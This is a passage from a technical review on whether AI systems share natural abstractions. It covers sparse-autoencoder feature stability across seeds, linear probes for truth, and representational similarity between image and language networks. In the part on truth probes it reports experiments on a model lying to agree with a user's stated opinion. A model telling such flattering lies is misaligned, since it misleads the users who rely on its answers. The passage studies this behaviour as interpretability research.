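Researchers have barely begun to apply condensation to real networks. In one early experiment, the data contained seven known concepts, and SAE features achieved 86% of the improvement in score that the true concepts would have given. On another task, the shared concept was which of 50 words began a list, and the SAE's best features each stood for a single word. An older method that finds the directions of greatest variation did better, because each of its features divided the words more evenly. Eisenstat's theorem is that good condensations agree with each other,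 but the experimenter didn't test whether two SAEs with good scores do.

### Who chooses the observables

Both theories assume that Ann and Ben have already agreed on a set of observables. Critics object that the choice of observables can create or destroy a natural latent.

Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall, and are otherwise placed independently. Either particle's position determines the side, so the side is a natural latent of the two positions. Physicists often describe two particles instead by their centre of mass and the displacement from one to the other. This description contains the same information, but only the centre of mass determines the side, so the side is no longer redundant.

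Wentworth rules out mixing distant variables by appealing to locality, and adds that an agent's senses don't blend distant patches either. A physicist working on a related problem in quantum mechanics also starts from locality, and looks for descriptions that survive any change within a patch of space but not changes that mix patches.

The critics doubt that this is enough. A chain of small changes to overlapping neighbourhoods can add up to a change that mixes many distant variables, so it is hard to say which changes count as local. One could reply that we can calculate the centre of mass from local measurements afterwards, but that doesn't explain why minds find it useful.

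Locality gives a better answer for the physical world than for the inside of a network. If two language models read the same text, its first and second halves can at least serve as X₁ and X₂ for both. An activation vector doesn't come divided into patches in the same way. To apply the theorem to activations, someone would first have to choose how to group hundreds of neurons, and that choice might determine which natural latents they found.

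### What the theorems leave out

Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent a long time studying an earlier version of Wentworth's theory. He liked its goal but was unimpressed by the mathematics. Anyone who wants to predict a gas molecule's behavior far ahead ends up relying on the same few summaries, and Soares hoped that concepts like "window" might be inevitable in a similar but weaker way.

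But the theorem he examined dealt with infinitely many variables, and there are only finitely many windows. Other critics similarly argued that a theorem about what survives at infinite distance would miss a gear's rotation, which matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise long before it could reach another galaxy. Wentworth agreed that finite cases were what mattered, and later said they had been harder than he expected.

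The 2025 theorem answers this objection, since it needs only two observables and gives an explicit error bound. It doesn't answer Soares's other main complaint, that the theory assumed short summaries of the evidence exist when the interesting problem was to explain why they do. Wentworth conceded that this was a large gap. He and Lorell now state exactly when a natural latent exists, but they haven't shown that natural latents are common in the world. Soares guesses that there are a great many natural abstractions once the definition is loose enough to include windows, and that which ones a mind uses depends heavily on its architecture, training and goals.

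The theorem also doesn't account for how hard translation is. An encrypted message still contains all the original information, even if nobody can recover it in practice without the key. This criticism, which Wentworth accepts as well, matters most for 1c, the claim that minds can learn each other's abstractions.

Another criticism is that the theory should draw more on learning theory, which studies how much data and computation a learner needs. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about what minds learn, but the translation theorem assumes two agents who already make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell give reasons why learners might favour natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to pass its information through a narrow channel would tend to keep it and drop the rest. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it would suit a system that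 must not depend on any single input. These arguments are plausible, but Wentworth and Lorell offer them as intuitions, and they remain unproved for actual neural networks.

### What would contradict the theory

The result to look for is a pair of systems that make the same predictions, where one has a natural latent that the other's latent variable doesn't determine, even though that variable mediates between the same observables. The theorem rules this out when all its conditions hold. A convincing case would therefore mean that real networks don't meet those conditions closely enough for the theorem to be useful, and defenders could no longer cite it as a reason to expect shared concepts.

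Researchers could look for such a case in language models. Let X₁ be the first half of a passage and X₂ the second half. When a model predicts the second half, everything it uses from the first must pass through the activations that later tokens can draw on, so together these activations mediate between the first half and the model's predictions of the second. If nearly every passage stays in one language, the language is redundant across the two halves, and the activations of any model that predicts well must determine it. To test a natural latent in the full sense, researchers would need a variable that also accounts for everything else the two halves share, such as the topic and the author's style.

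A low cosine between SAE features is not a contradiction of this kind. Nobody has shown that the features are natural latents. A feature may describe something that appears in only one place, or something that other observables reveal only partly, and the theorem covers neither case. The SAE's activations may also fail to mediate, because they describe one layer, usually one token at a time, while later tokens can draw on many other layers and tokens.

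The cosine also measures the wrong relationship. The theorem limits how uncertain you can be about Ann's latent once you know the whole of Ben's, whereas a cosine compares only one direction with another. Neither of Ben's two bits alone gives any information about T, but together they determine it exactly. For the same reason, a high cosine doesn't establish agreement in the theorem's sense. If two directions have a cosine of 0.7, each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

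A more relevant test would use all the features in one dictionary to predict a single feature in another, and measure the remaining uncertainty. Low uncertainty would show that the first dictionary contained the information in that feature, even if none of its own features resembled it. High uncertainty would count against the theory only if the predicted feature was close to a natural latent and the first dictionary preserved the information its network used to make predictions.

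## Dictionaries and probes trained on one fixed network

The convergence theorems support comparing whole dictionaries, but most experiments so far have compared single features. When a feature in one dictionary has no match in another dictionary of the same network, it could be an accident of one training run, a real concept that the other run missed, or one piece of a region that the other run divided differently. Only the last would count against the idea of unique parts.

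### Features that never find a partner

Paulo and Belrose found that most features on Pythia 160M either had a close counterpart in the second dictionary or were assigned a partner that bore little resemblance to them. They trained seven more dictionaries with new SAE seeds to see whether the unmatched features would appear in those. Many didn't, and on average about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

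About 58% of features lack a match in any given other run. If every feature were equally likely to go missing, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would lack a match in all eight. The observed share is far higher, so some features must be very easy to find again and others nearly impossible.

Most of the second group are probably not lost concepts. If 35% of each dictionary's 32,768 features are unmatched, that is about 11,500 per dictionary, so the nine dictionaries would contain more than 100,000 features that only one of them found, all describing the output of a single block of a small network. If the runs were sampling from one long list of concepts, they should eventually repeat each other. Paulo and Belrose found that the unmatched share fell slowly as they added dictionaries, and that a curve levelling off above zero fitted it much better than one that kept falling towards zero. However, nine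 runs are few for such an extrapolation.

Some unmatched features do look like lost concepts. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal text such as disclaimers and licences, and its description scored 0.91. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to punctuation. But on average, the more runs share a feature, the better its description predicts its activity.

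### Dictionary size and type

Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell when they gave the SAEs more features or let more features be active at once, and rose with longer training. They concluded that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale".

Gerasimov and colleagues found no such general trend. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features cut the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. Paulo and Belrose mostly trained on the output of one block, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues trained on the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds.

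A dictionary's size affects which features appear as well as how many match. Leask and colleagues, whose work Paulo and Belrose discuss, found that a general feature in a small dictionary may be replaced by several more specific ones in a larger one. They also split single features into more specific ones with another SAE. Paulo and Belrose therefore suggest thinking of features as categories that can be divided into smaller ones.

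This could explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries of equal size. Because the number of features is limited, one run might learn features for breeds of dog and another for kinds of boat. Each dictionary would contain real concepts that the other lacked. This would not count against 1b, the claim that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, as long as every run that divided dogs divided them into the same breeds.

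The type of SAE matters a great deal. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. In the versions shown here, about 60 features were active at a time:

| SAE type | How it keeps sums short | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Penalises total activity | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | Must work at several limits on the number active | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
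| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number of the most active | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The SAE types that agree more across seeds mostly reconstruct the activations less well. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that L1 SAEs depend less on the seed than TopK SAEs do. But Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that on Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs agreed more across seeds than the six other types they compared, including the standard L1 type.

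Differences in measurement may explain part of this conflict. Song and colleagues averaged the cosine over all matched pairs, so the many rare, poorly matched features in their L1 SAEs lowered the score. They also tuned each type of SAE to maximize agreement. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that different numbers of dead features (ones that never activate) explain some of the conflict. For now, any claim about which type of SAE is most consistent needs to specify how consistency was measured.

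### What unstable features are like

Gerasimov and colleagues trained the TopK SAEs for longer, increasing the training data from 10 million tokens. The unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

The stable and unstable features responded to different kinds of text. A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one to phrases that express a purpose, such as "so as to". The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the automatically written descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted them into the two classes with 88% accuracy.

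Gerasimov and colleagues then removed some of the features from the SAE's reconstructions and put the results back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active less often and usually more weakly, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

This fits the idea that unstable features are mostly noise, but an average over ordinary text is a poor test for rare concepts. A feature for country names in court citations could matter a lot in a legal opinion but make no visible difference to the average.

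The directions of the unstable features suggest that they are more than noise. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a dictionary's unstable features from their directions alone, and it worked about as well on dictionaries from other seeds. The unstable features therefore tend to lie in the same region each time, even though the individual directions change. The main axes of one run's unstable features also captured another run's unstable features nearly as well as that run's own axes did.

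In GPT-2, however, this region has far more than a plane's two dimensions. By the researchers' measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupy roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. Even a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of the squared length of an average direction. So the shared region shows that instability has a pattern, but it is much weaker evidence of shared content than two dictionaries spanning the same plane would be.

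In the artificial data, where 20 true features lay in one plane, Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of the features that the SAEs had missed. They took samples in which exactly one unstable feature was active and subtracted everything the SAE had attributed to the stable ones. The remainders clustered around true features. Replacing the unstable features with the centres of these clusters brought the dictionary much closer to the true features. The method requires the number of features in advance, so it isn't a practical tool, but it shows that a better method can find features that SAEs miss.

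They also trained SAEs with different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights, which is the most useful null control for judging matches. Stable features almost disappeared, although many features still had descriptions that predicted their activity well. Stable features in the trained network therefore depend on something the network learned, so agreement across seeds is a better sign of learning than a plausible description is.

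### Removing a feature and its match

Two features can point in nearly the same direction but be active on different inputs, in which case they don't represent the same thing. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect on the network. The networks were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors. Li removed a feature's contribution from one layer, let the later layers run, and recorded how the output changed. Then he did the same with the feature's match from an SAE with another seed, and compared the two changes:

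error = (sum of |second change − first change|²) / (sum of |first change|²)

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Each setting had five SAEs and 2,560 matched pairs. Li called a match strong if the cosine was above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions.

| Setting | Pairs that passed | Strong matches | Strong matches that failed |
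|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 512 | 41% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,338 | 21% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 2,016 | 11% |

No pair passed in either control, one where the second SAE's directions stayed random and one where Li shuffled the matches among the trained features, so the passes reflect real agreement. In these three settings, only strong matches passed.

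The low figure for layer 6 may have more to do with the SAEs than with the network. SAEs are supposed to describe each image patch as a sum of a few features, but these used about 550 per patch, compared with 76 in the setting where 70% passed.

Li's results also show that the usual threshold for a match is lax. At the layer where the features are removed, the error works out as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how closely the features' activity agrees across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given c and ρ, the error is lowest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². If two features have a cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even if they are active on exactly the same inputs. To get it down to 0.25, cρ has to be at least 0.87. The error at the layer isn't quite the same as the error at the output, but it predicted whether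 a pair would pass in about 99% of cases.

If the second SAE has just divided the same content differently, several of its features together should do better than a single match. Li tried adding together as many as eight features from the second SAE, and also tried a weighted sum of all its features. Neither helped much. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 weak matches, and at most 11 of them passed with the weighted sum.

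This result is weaker evidence against shared content than it seems, because dictionaries that share content can still fail the test. Dictionaries A and B, for example, describe the same plane equally well but have no features in common. The best weighted sum of B's three features imitates one of A's with an error of about 0.64 at the layer, far above the 0.25 needed to pass. B's features switch on and off at different angles from A's, and no fixed weights can correct for that. Yet removing all three of A's features would have the same effect as removing all three of B's. A fairer test of shared content would compare groups of features rather than individual ones.

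### Agreement that comes from the training method

One response to mismatches is to change the training so that runs agree more, but this doesn't necessarily bring the features closer to the truth. In an extreme case, runs would agree perfectly if the method ignored the data and always returned the same dictionary.

Archetypal SAEs build each direction as a weighted average of representative data points, and their developers reported that the method gave much more stable dictionaries. But Brzozowski and Chung found that the developers' runs all started from the same dictionary. The distance between any two runs was therefore zero before training began, and it stayed at zero when Brzozowski and Chung replicated the method on Pythia 160M.

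They then gave the archetypal SAEs different random starts. The runs moved closer together during training, but more slowly than runs of ordinary TopK SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run (1 minus the cosine) was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for TopK. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where runs that start far apart converge. Only stabilization is evidence that the data lead different runs to the same answer.

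Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, began from the same seed. They suspect that this shared starting point helped another group match features between neighbouring layers.

Penalising large weights is a less artificial way to raise agreement. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, did this with TopK SAEs on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Among the features that survived training, the share that matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

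However, the penalty removed most features, leaving 1,699 out of 16,384 in one setting. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the main benefit came from choosing a better dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE of that size might learn similar features. Still, the number of shared features seems to have risen from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), so the gain didn't come only from deleting bad features. The remaining features were also more useful for steering the model's output. Adding one to the activations moved the text towards the feature's described meaning 13% of the time, up from 6%, although this counts only features for which the researchers could get a valid description.

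Song and colleagues tested how agreement between runs relates to truth, using artificial data with known features. Agreement was a good guide to the truth when the dictionary had exactly as many entries as there were true features. In that setting, TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, and their runs agreed about as closely. Standard L1 SAEs reached only 0.63 on both measures.

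Agreement between runs was a worse guide to recovery when the dictionary was too large. With 160 entries for 80 true features, the SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77, because each run filled the extra entries in its own way. Two runs can therefore match poorly even when both recover the true features almost perfectly. With only 80 entries for 800 true features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60.

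A single SAE can have too many entries for common concepts and too few for rare ones, because common features take up a disproportionate share of the dictionary. This matches Song and colleagues' results on Pythia 160M, where the average cosine similarity between matched features was 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest.

Higher agreement is therefore some evidence of truer features when the runs start from different places, the agreement disappears on a random network, and reconstruction doesn't get worse. Gerasimov and colleagues came close to meeting all these conditions by pooling features from many SAEs, keeping the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly training the resulting dictionary. The dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. But some of the chosen features became less reproducible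 during the training, presumably because less reproducible directions reconstructed the activations better.

None of this rules out a bias common to all SAEs. If SAEs are biased towards frequent, simple patterns, then they will learn those patterns from every seed, whether or not the network uses them as units. Song and colleagues similarly warn that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness to what the network does.

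### Why probes for one concept can point in different directions

Probes avoid some of these difficulties because the researcher chooses the concept. They are also less sensitive to their random starting weights. With a suitable penalty on large weights, a standard linear probe has a single best solution for a given set of examples, so two probes trained well on the same examples should find the same direction. When probes disagree, the cause is usually a difference in the examples, the layer or the prompt.

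Two probes can point in different directions and still rank every input the same way. A probe w scores an activation vector x by computing w · x. If the activations never vary along some direction v, adding v to the probe changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Suppose w has length 1 and we form two new probes, w + v₁ and w + v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are two such directions, each of length 2 and at right angles to w and to each other. The cosine between the new probes is 1/5.

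Real activations leave a lot of room for this. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimate that their data effectively vary along fewer than 100 directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions. They therefore compare probes with a weighted cosine:

(wᵀΣv) / (√(wᵀΣw) × √(vᵀΣv))

Σ is the covariance of the activations, so this is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In their experiments, it predicted how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on another with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The strong fit is partly true by construction, since a probe whose scores closely track those of an accurate probe will also be accurate. But the result shows that a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence that two probes read different concepts.

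A network may also store the same information more than once. Ying and colleagues trained a probe for truth, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five probes were all at right angles to one another, and each predicted accurately whether statements of several kinds were true. Someone who compared these probes by cosine similarity would conclude that they had nothing in common.

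### Whether networks have one direction for truth

Researchers have studied probe disagreement most closely for the concept of truth. Early probes could tell true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that some failed on negated statements. A probe that correctly labeled "Paris is in France" as true might get "Paris is not in Australia" wrong. These failures suggested that the probes had learned something other than truth.

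Bürger and colleagues then proposed that two directions are involved. One, call it g, separates true from false whether or not the sentence contains "not". The other, p, separates them too, but reverses for negated sentences. The difference between true and false is then g + p for ordinary sentences and g − p for negated ones. A probe that learns g + p from ordinary sentences will separate negated ones by

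(g + p) · (g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

If g is longer than p, the probe still works on negated sentences. If p is longer, it labels true negated sentences false and false ones true, and if the two are equally long, it does no better than chance. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences can find g.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that all of this depends on the layer. They trained probes on every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using statements about which country a city is in. From layers 4 to 10, probes trained on ordinary statements got negated ones almost perfectly backwards. In those layers, the reversing direction accounted for much more of the variation related to truth than the general direction did. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions accounted for about a third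 each. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated, and the same kind of probe classified negated statements well.

So the early probes' failure on negation doesn't show that the network lacks a general direction for truth. At least in this model, the direction becomes prominent only partway through the computation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly suggested that whether a probe succeeds on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe.

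Other failures are harder to explain away. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that required counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on a two-city version scored only 0.57 on these, where 0.5 is guessing, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. The network's activations therefore contained the information, but training on the two-city version hadn't produced the right direction for reading it.

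Changing the prompt to ask the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, produced probes for simple facts that were nearly at right angles to the original ones in some layers. With the new prompt, probes also generalized better, and those trained on one-step arithmetic sorted the simple statements about cities almost perfectly. That result would be very surprising if arithmetic and geography had nothing in common in the network.

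Related work tries to detect whether a model's own answer is correct, rather than whether a statement it reads is true. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that classifiers trained on different tasks had little similarity and didn't transfer. When restricted to a few components of the activation vector, classifiers for different tasks used almost entirely different ones. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found the same pattern across three tasks in five models, with no cosine above 0.31 between any two tasks' directions.

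The cosines alone prove little, for the reasons already given. The failure to transfer is evidence, but it isn't clear that it is evidence about truth. A model may get science questions right because it has memorized the facts, and avoid popular misconceptions for a different reason. "My answer is correct" could then be a single concept for the person grading the answers but not for the network.

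Ying and colleagues try to reconcile the conflicting results by arguing that both general and specific directions exist. Their main experiments used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but accuracy was close to chance when the model lied to agree with a user's stated opinion. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, including those lies.

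Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction existed and that the narrower probes had missed it. This seems right for the five kinds of truth, because a probe trained on one of them could not have learned the others separately. The conclusion is less convincing for lies told to please a user. Suppose truth lay along direction a for facts and along an unrelated direction b for those lies, with the component along a constant across the lies and the component along b constant across the facts. A probe trained on both could learn a + b and classify both perfectly, even though they shared no truth direction. A better test would be to train the probe on every dataset except those lies and then evaluate it on them.

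In steering experiments, Ying and colleagues also found that pushing the activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing along a general truth direction made it slightly worse. They infer that the model may encode general truth without using it to generate text. If so, a general truth probe would detect a property of the activations that has little effect on the model's answers.

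Further training can also change how the directions relate. When probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth were tested on lies told to please the user, they scored 0.74 before the model was trained as a chat assistant and 0.62 afterwards. The smaller Llama models and the Qwen models showed the same pattern. Both versions of each model learned from the same initial text, so the relation between these two kinds of truth depends partly on what the model was later rewarded for doing.

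### What a human label does to the evidence

A probe is trained on labels that people supplied, so its success can't show that a network would have picked out the concept unaided. Poulis and colleagues trained their city probes on 1,116 statements, each represented by an activation vector of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe with more dimensions than examples can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Testing the probe on new statements rules out that kind of memorising, but the researcher still chose the concept.

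The label also produces some of the agreement between networks. If you train probes for truth on two networks with the same labels, and both are 95% accurate, they must agree on at least 90% of the test statements, even if one network represents truth as a basic concept and the other has only scattered features that correlate with it. This is a much weaker kind of convergence than two dictionaries learning the same feature without labels.

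Probe behavior that the labels didn't determine is better evidence. The labels on ordinary statements didn't determine how the probes trained on them would classify statements containing "not", so the fact that these probes get negated statements backwards in early layers and right in later ones reflects something about the network. Similarly, if probes trained on the same narrow set of examples generalized to new cases in the same way across many different networks, the labels couldn't explain the agreement. The similar pattern in the Llama and Qwen models is a small example, though both families were trained on human writing and as chat assistants.

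The number of labeled examples a probe needs could also be informative. If the argument from children's word learning is right, natural concepts should take very few. Researchers could compare how many examples a probe needs for a human concept with how many it needs for an artificial concept that is just as simple to define, such as whether the name of the city in the same statements has an even number of letters. If human concepts consistently needed far fewer examples, even in networks trained on data other than human text, that would support 1d, the claim that humans and machines use the same natural abstractions, much more strongly than high accuracy alone does.

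## How similar independently trained networks are

Comparing separately trained networks is a closer test of shared concepts than comparing two dictionaries of one network. The networks' neurons are in no common order, so most researchers show both networks the same inputs and check whether inputs that are close together in one network's representations are also close together in the other's.

### Two ways to measure similarity

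Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall arrangement of the inputs. It takes three steps:

1. Show both networks the same n inputs and record an activation vector for each. Subtract each network's average vector from all of its vectors.
2. For each network, take the dot product of every pair of vectors. The result is an n-by-n table K, with large entries for pairs of inputs whose vectors are long and point the same way.
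3. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine between the two lists:

CKA = (K_A · K_B) / (|K_A| |K_B|)

CKA can compare networks of different widths because the tables are the same size however many neurons each network has. Rotating a network's activations or scaling them uniformly doesn't change the score, but a linear map that stretches some directions more than others can change it. The directions along which activity varies most dominate the score because they produce the largest entries in the tables.

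The mutual nearest-neighbour score is simpler. It again compares each input's k nearest neighbours in the two networks, but divides the number of shared neighbours by k, so two lists of ten that share six inputs now score 0.6. The final score averages these values over all inputs. It doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are or how the inputs outside the lists are arranged.

The two measures can disagree completely. For example, two networks might represent eight pictures of animals, one for each combination of species (cat or dog), colour (black or white) and pose (sitting or standing). Network A stores species as ±3, colour as ±1 and pose as ±0.5, and network B swaps the values for colour and pose. Their CKA is 0.99 because species dominates in both networks. But each animal's nearest neighbour is the one of the same species and colour in network A, and the one of the same species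 and pose in network B, so with k = 1 the neighbour score is 0. With k = 3, each animal's neighbours in both networks are the other three of its species, so the score is 1.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues used the neighbour score to compare networks trained on different kinds of data. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, showed the pictures to image networks and gave the captions to language models. With k = 10, language models that predicted text better had neighbour lists more like those of the image networks. They named their idea of a shared model of reality after Plato, who thought physical things were imperfect copies of ideal forms.

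This is more relevant to natural abstractions than a comparison of seeds, because a picture and its caption have little in common except their subject. But the agreement was low in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with the image network DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter language model, and reported a score of 0.135. This means that an average of 1.35 of a picture's ten neighbours were on both lists, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.

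### Why larger networks look more alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found local but not global convergence between networks. It also showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks being compared have nothing in common.

One cause is width. Suppose two unrelated networks each have d neurons, all independent and equally variable. Over n inputs, a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other will still correlate slightly by chance, typically by about 1/√n. The top half of the CKA formula amounts to adding up the squares of these correlations, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. There are d² pairs of neurons, which makes the sum about d²/n. The bottom half comes to about d + d²/n on the same scale, so unrelated networks score

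(d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

This chance score is close to d/n when there are many more inputs than neurons. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks of 128 neurons would score about 0.11, and two of 4,096 neurons about 0.80. Real networks have lower chance scores because their activity varies mostly along a limited number of directions, but the scores still tend to rise with width. The chance level of the neighbour score is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

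The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and keep the highest score. That makes 144 comparisons for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the comparisons aren't independent, but the highest score still tends to rise by chance as their number grows.

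Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They paired each picture with a random caption, which leaves the activation vectors, the width and the number of layers as they were and destroys only the correspondence. They used the same shuffle for every layer, took the highest score again, and repeated this many times. The threshold c is roughly the score that 95% of shuffles stay below. The calibrated score is then

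(observed score − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if the observed score is below c. To take invented numbers, a small model with a score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10 would get 0.22. A larger model with a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30 would get only 0.14, although its raw score was higher.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs, each with one image network and one language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with the image networks from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between capability and the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the networks matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how close those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared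 neighbourhoods rather than a shared global arrangement.

### Who is near whom, and how near

The neighbour score is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical distances, so it isn't obvious which of these two differences explains the result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated them by adding a global measure that ignores distances.

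For each network, they linked the two closest inputs, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping pairs already connected through other inputs, until 1,023 links connected all 1,024 inputs. The new score is the share of links that two networks have in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of networks scored above chance, and the score generally rose with model size, much as the neighbour score did.

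You and colleagues then made both scores depend on distance by giving a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the networks. At one setting of this adjustable penalty, a link that was 10% longer in one network counted as 0.39 of a link, and the scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for the global links. The scores had to fall because the weights can only lower them. More importantly, their rise with model size also flattened, by similar amounts at both scales. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on relations at every scale but much less on distances.

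The claim about distances fits what Gröger and colleagues found. The claim about global relations is weaker, because the 1,023 links always include each input's link to its nearest neighbour, so the global score contains a lot of local information. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that image and language networks shared. The remaining links, which join clusters and carry the large-scale information, did agree more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement grew with model size. So the September paper improves the description of what networks share but adds little evidence that they converge globally.

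There is an appealing explanation for networks that share neighbours but not distances. Shi and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that two common training objectives lead to squared distances related by a curve:

g(D) = 2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

With t = 1, squared distances of 1 and 4 become about 0.79 and 1.73. Their order doesn't change, so neither does any list of neighbours, but the larger is now about twice the smaller instead of four times. If real networks differed in this way, they would have learned the same relations and represented them on different scales.

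Real image and language networks don't seem to differ in this way. When Shi and colleagues fitted an order-preserving curve to the networks' squared distances, it typically accounted for about 0.1% or less of the mismatch beyond what a straight line did. Most of the rest was disagreement about which pairs of inputs are closer together.

### Whether global convergence really vanished

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the calibration. After shuffling, the highest score tends to come from whichever layers score highest by chance, and these needn't be the layers that produced the real score. The threshold can therefore rise along a family of models faster than the similarity does, and the correction may remove a genuine trend. They measured how CKA with the image networks varied with language-model size in four families, using rank correlations:

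| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, where the raw scores rose faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues calibrated at one depth chosen in advance, either the middle or the last layer, the trend kept its original direction in all four families. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question. That seems right, although LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few to establish a trend in either direction.

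The trend in shared neighbours isn't completely reliable either. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, it was 0.84 with the preprocessing that Huh and colleagues used, but −0.92 when Shi and colleagues normalised the activation vectors differently. The trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00. There is good evidence that image and language networks share neighbours more often than chance, but much less that they share more as they grow. The natural abstraction hypothesis depends more on the sharing than on its increase with network size. The increase would matter to a defender who excuses today's disagreements by saying that more capable networks will agree.

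Koepke and colleagues give another reason to doubt that excuse. They tested 55 language models, including many released since the original work. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models scored higher than the old ones but were no more aligned with DINOv2, contrary to the old trend. The trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting ordinary text.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

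In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and they may not be very similar to it. If the collection has only a few cars, both networks will list the other cars as a car's neighbours because nothing more similar is available. In a collection of a million pictures, an image network can find cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car.

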